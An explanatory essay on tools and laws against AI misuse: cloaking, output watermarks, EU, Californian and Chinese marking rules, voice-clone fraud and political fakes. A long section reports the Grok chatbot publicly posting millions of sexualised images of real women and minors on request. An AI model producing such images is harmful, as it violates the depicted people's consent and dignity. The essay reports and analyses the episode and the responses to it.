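Friends post photographs of the illustrator, a conference puts her talk online, and old clients still display drawings she sent them years ago. How much these files matter depends on how the copier uses them. If he trains a model on many files, the protection depends on the share that are protected, though this share seemed to matter less for Glaze than for Fawkes. But someone who edits a photograph or clones a voice from a clip needs only one file, so even if 99 of 100 recordings of the illustrator are cloaked, he can use the one that isn't.

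Source protection is more useful to someone whose most valuable work is still to come than to a politician or an actor whom other people film every day. It cannot help people who don't know a photograph of them is online.

Tracing marks have the same gaps, and testing a closed language model for one may also require help from the company that runs it.

### Generators that add no mark

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate visible labelling of deepfakes in 18%. The audit counted each generator once, although the largest companies make far more pictures than the rest, so it doesn't show that 62% of generated pictures carry no mark. But for someone who wants to deceive the illustrator's client, the market share of the 31 generators without adequate machine-readable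 marking matters less than how many there are to choose from.

The audit took place before marking became a legal duty in the EU. The list of signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking is a rough guide to companies' intentions since then. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, or the image-generation company Midjourney.

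A company that hasn't signed may still mark its outputs. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs is also missing from the list, but *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names it as one of the AI companies that Google is partnering with on transparency. Signing does not guarantee marked outputs. Black Forest Labs, for example, has signed, but it also releases models for download and cannot supervise everyone who runs or modifies them.

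### Platforms that do not show the mark

Even if a mark survives an upload, viewers may never learn about it. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that labels help only where people encounter the content. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description, where few people would look.

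A test of one video cannot give a rate. The publication Indicator ran a larger test that autumn, posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them correctly. Both tests measured what viewers could see, so they do not show how many marks the platforms destroyed. A client who downloaded an unlabelled picture might still have found a watermark with the right detector. Both tests also predate the laws that now require marking, and platforms may have improved since.

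### What the marking laws require

The EU, California and China put the main duty on the companies that provide generators, but differ in what they require of platforms. The table shows the California law as amended in October 2025.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video, if the generator has over a million monthly users | Images, audio, video and text |
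| Visible label | Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it | The provider must offer users the option | The provider must add one where the content could mislead people |
| Large platforms | No duty in Article 50 to show providers' marks | Must keep and show records of origin from 2027 | Must check files for marks and label them |
| Start of providers' duty | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

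Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' outputs so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 a four-month grace period, which has now ended. The Commission and the member states' governments had proposed six months and the European Parliament three, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says that content generated and published before the rules applied needs no label, so the law does not cover older fakes.

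*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that a provider's marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. The duty to mark does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's material. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

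The feasibility clause matters most for text. In *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, Souverain (2025) compared the main types of text watermark with the four standards and found that none met all of them and that researchers had barely studied interoperability. That comparison predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's current text watermarks, but interoperability remains a problem because neither company's detector can read the other's marks. A company whose text watermark disappears after paraphrasing is not necessarily breaking the law, since no known method reliably survives paraphrasing.

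The code of practice turns these standards into concrete steps by requiring signatories to combine several layers of marking, including signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duty applies to them either way. The European Commission explains that signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

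Article 50 also applies to people and organisations that use the generators. They must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. By mid-November, 219 organisations had signed the part of the code that covers these duties, including Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. Such organisations are unlikely to make hoaxes. Their labels may help the public get used to AI disclosures, but people who intend to deceive will ignore the rule.

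California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of large generators to offer the public a free detection tool, which EU law does not. Its 2025 amendments address two of the gaps described above. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any standard record of origin they find in a file and must not knowingly remove it. Sites that host generators for download must not knowingly offer any that don't mark their output. The rule for hosting sites is a rare attempt to deal with open models, although it cannot affect copies that people already have.

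China's labelling measures place the most duties on platforms. A platform must label a file as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if the metadata has no such mark but the uploader declares that AI made it, and as suspected of being AI-generated if the platform finds only other traces of AI. The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously. A user can ask a provider for files without a visible label after accepting responsibility for labelling them, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The record could help investigators find the user, but it wouldn't warn anyone who sees the file.

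### Fraud with a cloned voice

Fraud works only if the victim believes the voice is real, so a label that reached the illustrator's client in time could prevent it. But a phone call has no obvious place for a label, so the client's phone would have to run a detector during the call. The fraudster can also avoid marks by running an open voice model.

A cloak is the only one of these tools that could keep the clone from being convincing, because it acts before the call and doesn't depend on the client. It fails if the fraudster finds one uncloaked recording or uses a purifier. A tracing mark might later show which recording he copied, but that would not identify him if the recording was public. The client is better protected by routinely calling the illustrator back on her usual number before sending money, which needs no special technology.

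Marking has a better chance of working in advertisements, because a platform can examine the file before anyone sees it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram with billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-generated or altered content to suggest that public figures had made money from an investment. The Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed such tactics.

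The remedies it suggested, such as verifying advertisers, making it easier to report scams in bulk and exchanging warnings with banks, mostly concern the advertiser's identity and behaviour. Scanning for watermarks could add to these, but would miss any advertisement made with a generator that doesn't mark its output. Verifying advertisers also works against scams that involve no AI. Meta can still reply to the findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

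### Political deception

Politicians cannot protect every image and recording of themselves at the source, because broadcasters, opponents and passers-by all make them. Labelling AI output is better suited to political fakes, since voters mainly need to know whether the event shown happened. The fakes also circulate long enough for reporters to check them, as reporters did with the hoax picture of Mitch McConnell.

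Marking is most likely to help people who would otherwise share a fake unknowingly, and their audiences. A campaign that plans to deceive can use a generator that doesn't mark its output. A politician who wants to prove that a recording is false can say where he was at the time, or produce a signed original if the fake is an altered version of real footage. If he can forge marks, they also give him a new way to discredit genuine footage.

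### Imitation of an artist's style

An AI imitation can harm the illustrator in two ways. A forger may deceive a buyer by selling a generated drawing as hers, and a watermark or the lack of her signature on the file could expose the deception. A client may also buy a cheap imitation knowing that AI made it, in which case the illustrator loses the commission even if the drawing is labeled.

A cloak is the only one of these tools that might prevent the second kind of harm. It also has the best chance of covering the images that matter when it is used to protect style, because the illustrator can cloak each new drawing before she releases it. However, ordinary image tools remove much of the protection.

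Tracing may help her more in a dispute. Copyright generally protects particular works and not a style, so a resemblance between a model's drawings and hers proves little by itself. Evidence that the model trained on her files is more useful, especially if she licensed them on terms that excluded training. She would still need a law or contract that gives her a claim.

### Sexual images and the Grok episode

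Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, traced the surge to 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

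To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters had AI models classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were most likely sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed about 65% as sexualised, including images of men and children. From this it estimated a total of about three million sexualised images.

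These totals are not counts of victims, because the Center did not look at the users' requests and its estimate cannot separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin analysed about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added without consent, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*. This is good evidence that real people were a main target, but the sample is too small to show how many of the three million images were altered photographs.

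*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center based this number on 101 images in its sample, so the true total could be anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000 by chance alone. Its definition of a sexualised image also included swimwear and underwear, which is broader than many legal definitions of abuse material. Even the lowest of these numbers would be an enormous amount of harm in 11 days.

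The episode is a good test of whether a label can remedy this kind of harm. The pictures appeared under the name of a well-known chatbot, often beneath the request that produced them, so a watermark could hardly have made their origin clearer. The women still objected. "I didn’t give you my permission," one wrote, demanding that Grok delete a picture of her. She objected that the image existed and that strangers could see it, whether or not they took it for a photograph.

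A label could still limit some further damage after the injury. Without one, someone who received a copy separated from the original post might think it was real, and an employer or a relative might act on that belief. A machine-readable mark could also help platforms find copies and investigators identify the generator.

Cloaks probably would not have prevented much of it either. Nasery and colleagues tested four, which spoiled few edits on commercial editors, including xAI's, although those tests used other pictures and instructions. Many of the photographs would also have been online already. Conger and colleagues report that the women included celebrities but also everyday users of X, who had little reason to think they needed protection.

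Restrictions on the generator had a larger effect. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a sample of more than 20,000 Grok images from around the New Year contained people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%, according to the group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X had limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users on 8 January, which also greatly reduced the total number of images. The following week, X said it would block requests to show real people in revealing clothing.

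The restrictions were incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly stopped putting women in bikinis on X but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexual images, which AI Forensics found could be far more explicit. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted such images.

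The problem also extends beyond xAI. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes nonconsensual AI images on X from other sources, and a post that offered readers the chance to see a neighbour without clothes. An operator's restrictions and watermark both affect only its own generator, but restrictions can stop the picture from being made.

### Laws that act on the misuse itself

In response to such tools, the EU added a ban to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark outputs.

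Consent decides whether the ban applies, so labelling a picture as AI-generated is no defence. A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system for this purpose, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule by using any system for this purpose, even one with good safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse, but they don't include watermarks.

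The ban would not have covered everything Grok produced in January. The regulation's explanatory text excludes realistic partial nudity if it reveals no intimate parts and depicts no sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures put women in bikinis or underwear, and the published estimates count these together with more explicit ones, so it is unclear how many of the 1.8 million images the new rule would have prohibited. The regulation leaves in place national laws on privacy or a person's image, which may cover some of the rest.

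In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This helps the victim regardless of which generator made the image or whether it carries a mark. But the victim first has to find the image, and other people may already have copied it.

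Likeness laws protect people against a wider range of imitations. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, protects a person's voice as well as their name and image, and allows claims against companies whose tools mainly imitate people without permission. Such a law could help the illustrator against a business that sells clones of her voice, but would do little against an anonymous caller abroad. It does not protect her drawing style.

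British regulators have powers over platforms and their complaint systems. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom's investigation of X over the Grok images, opened in January, reached the decision stage only in October. In Vergnolle's view, the European Commission's own investigation is still a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing platform rules. The speed of enforcement matters a great deal to the women in the pictures, because Grok posted most of the images in little more than a week.
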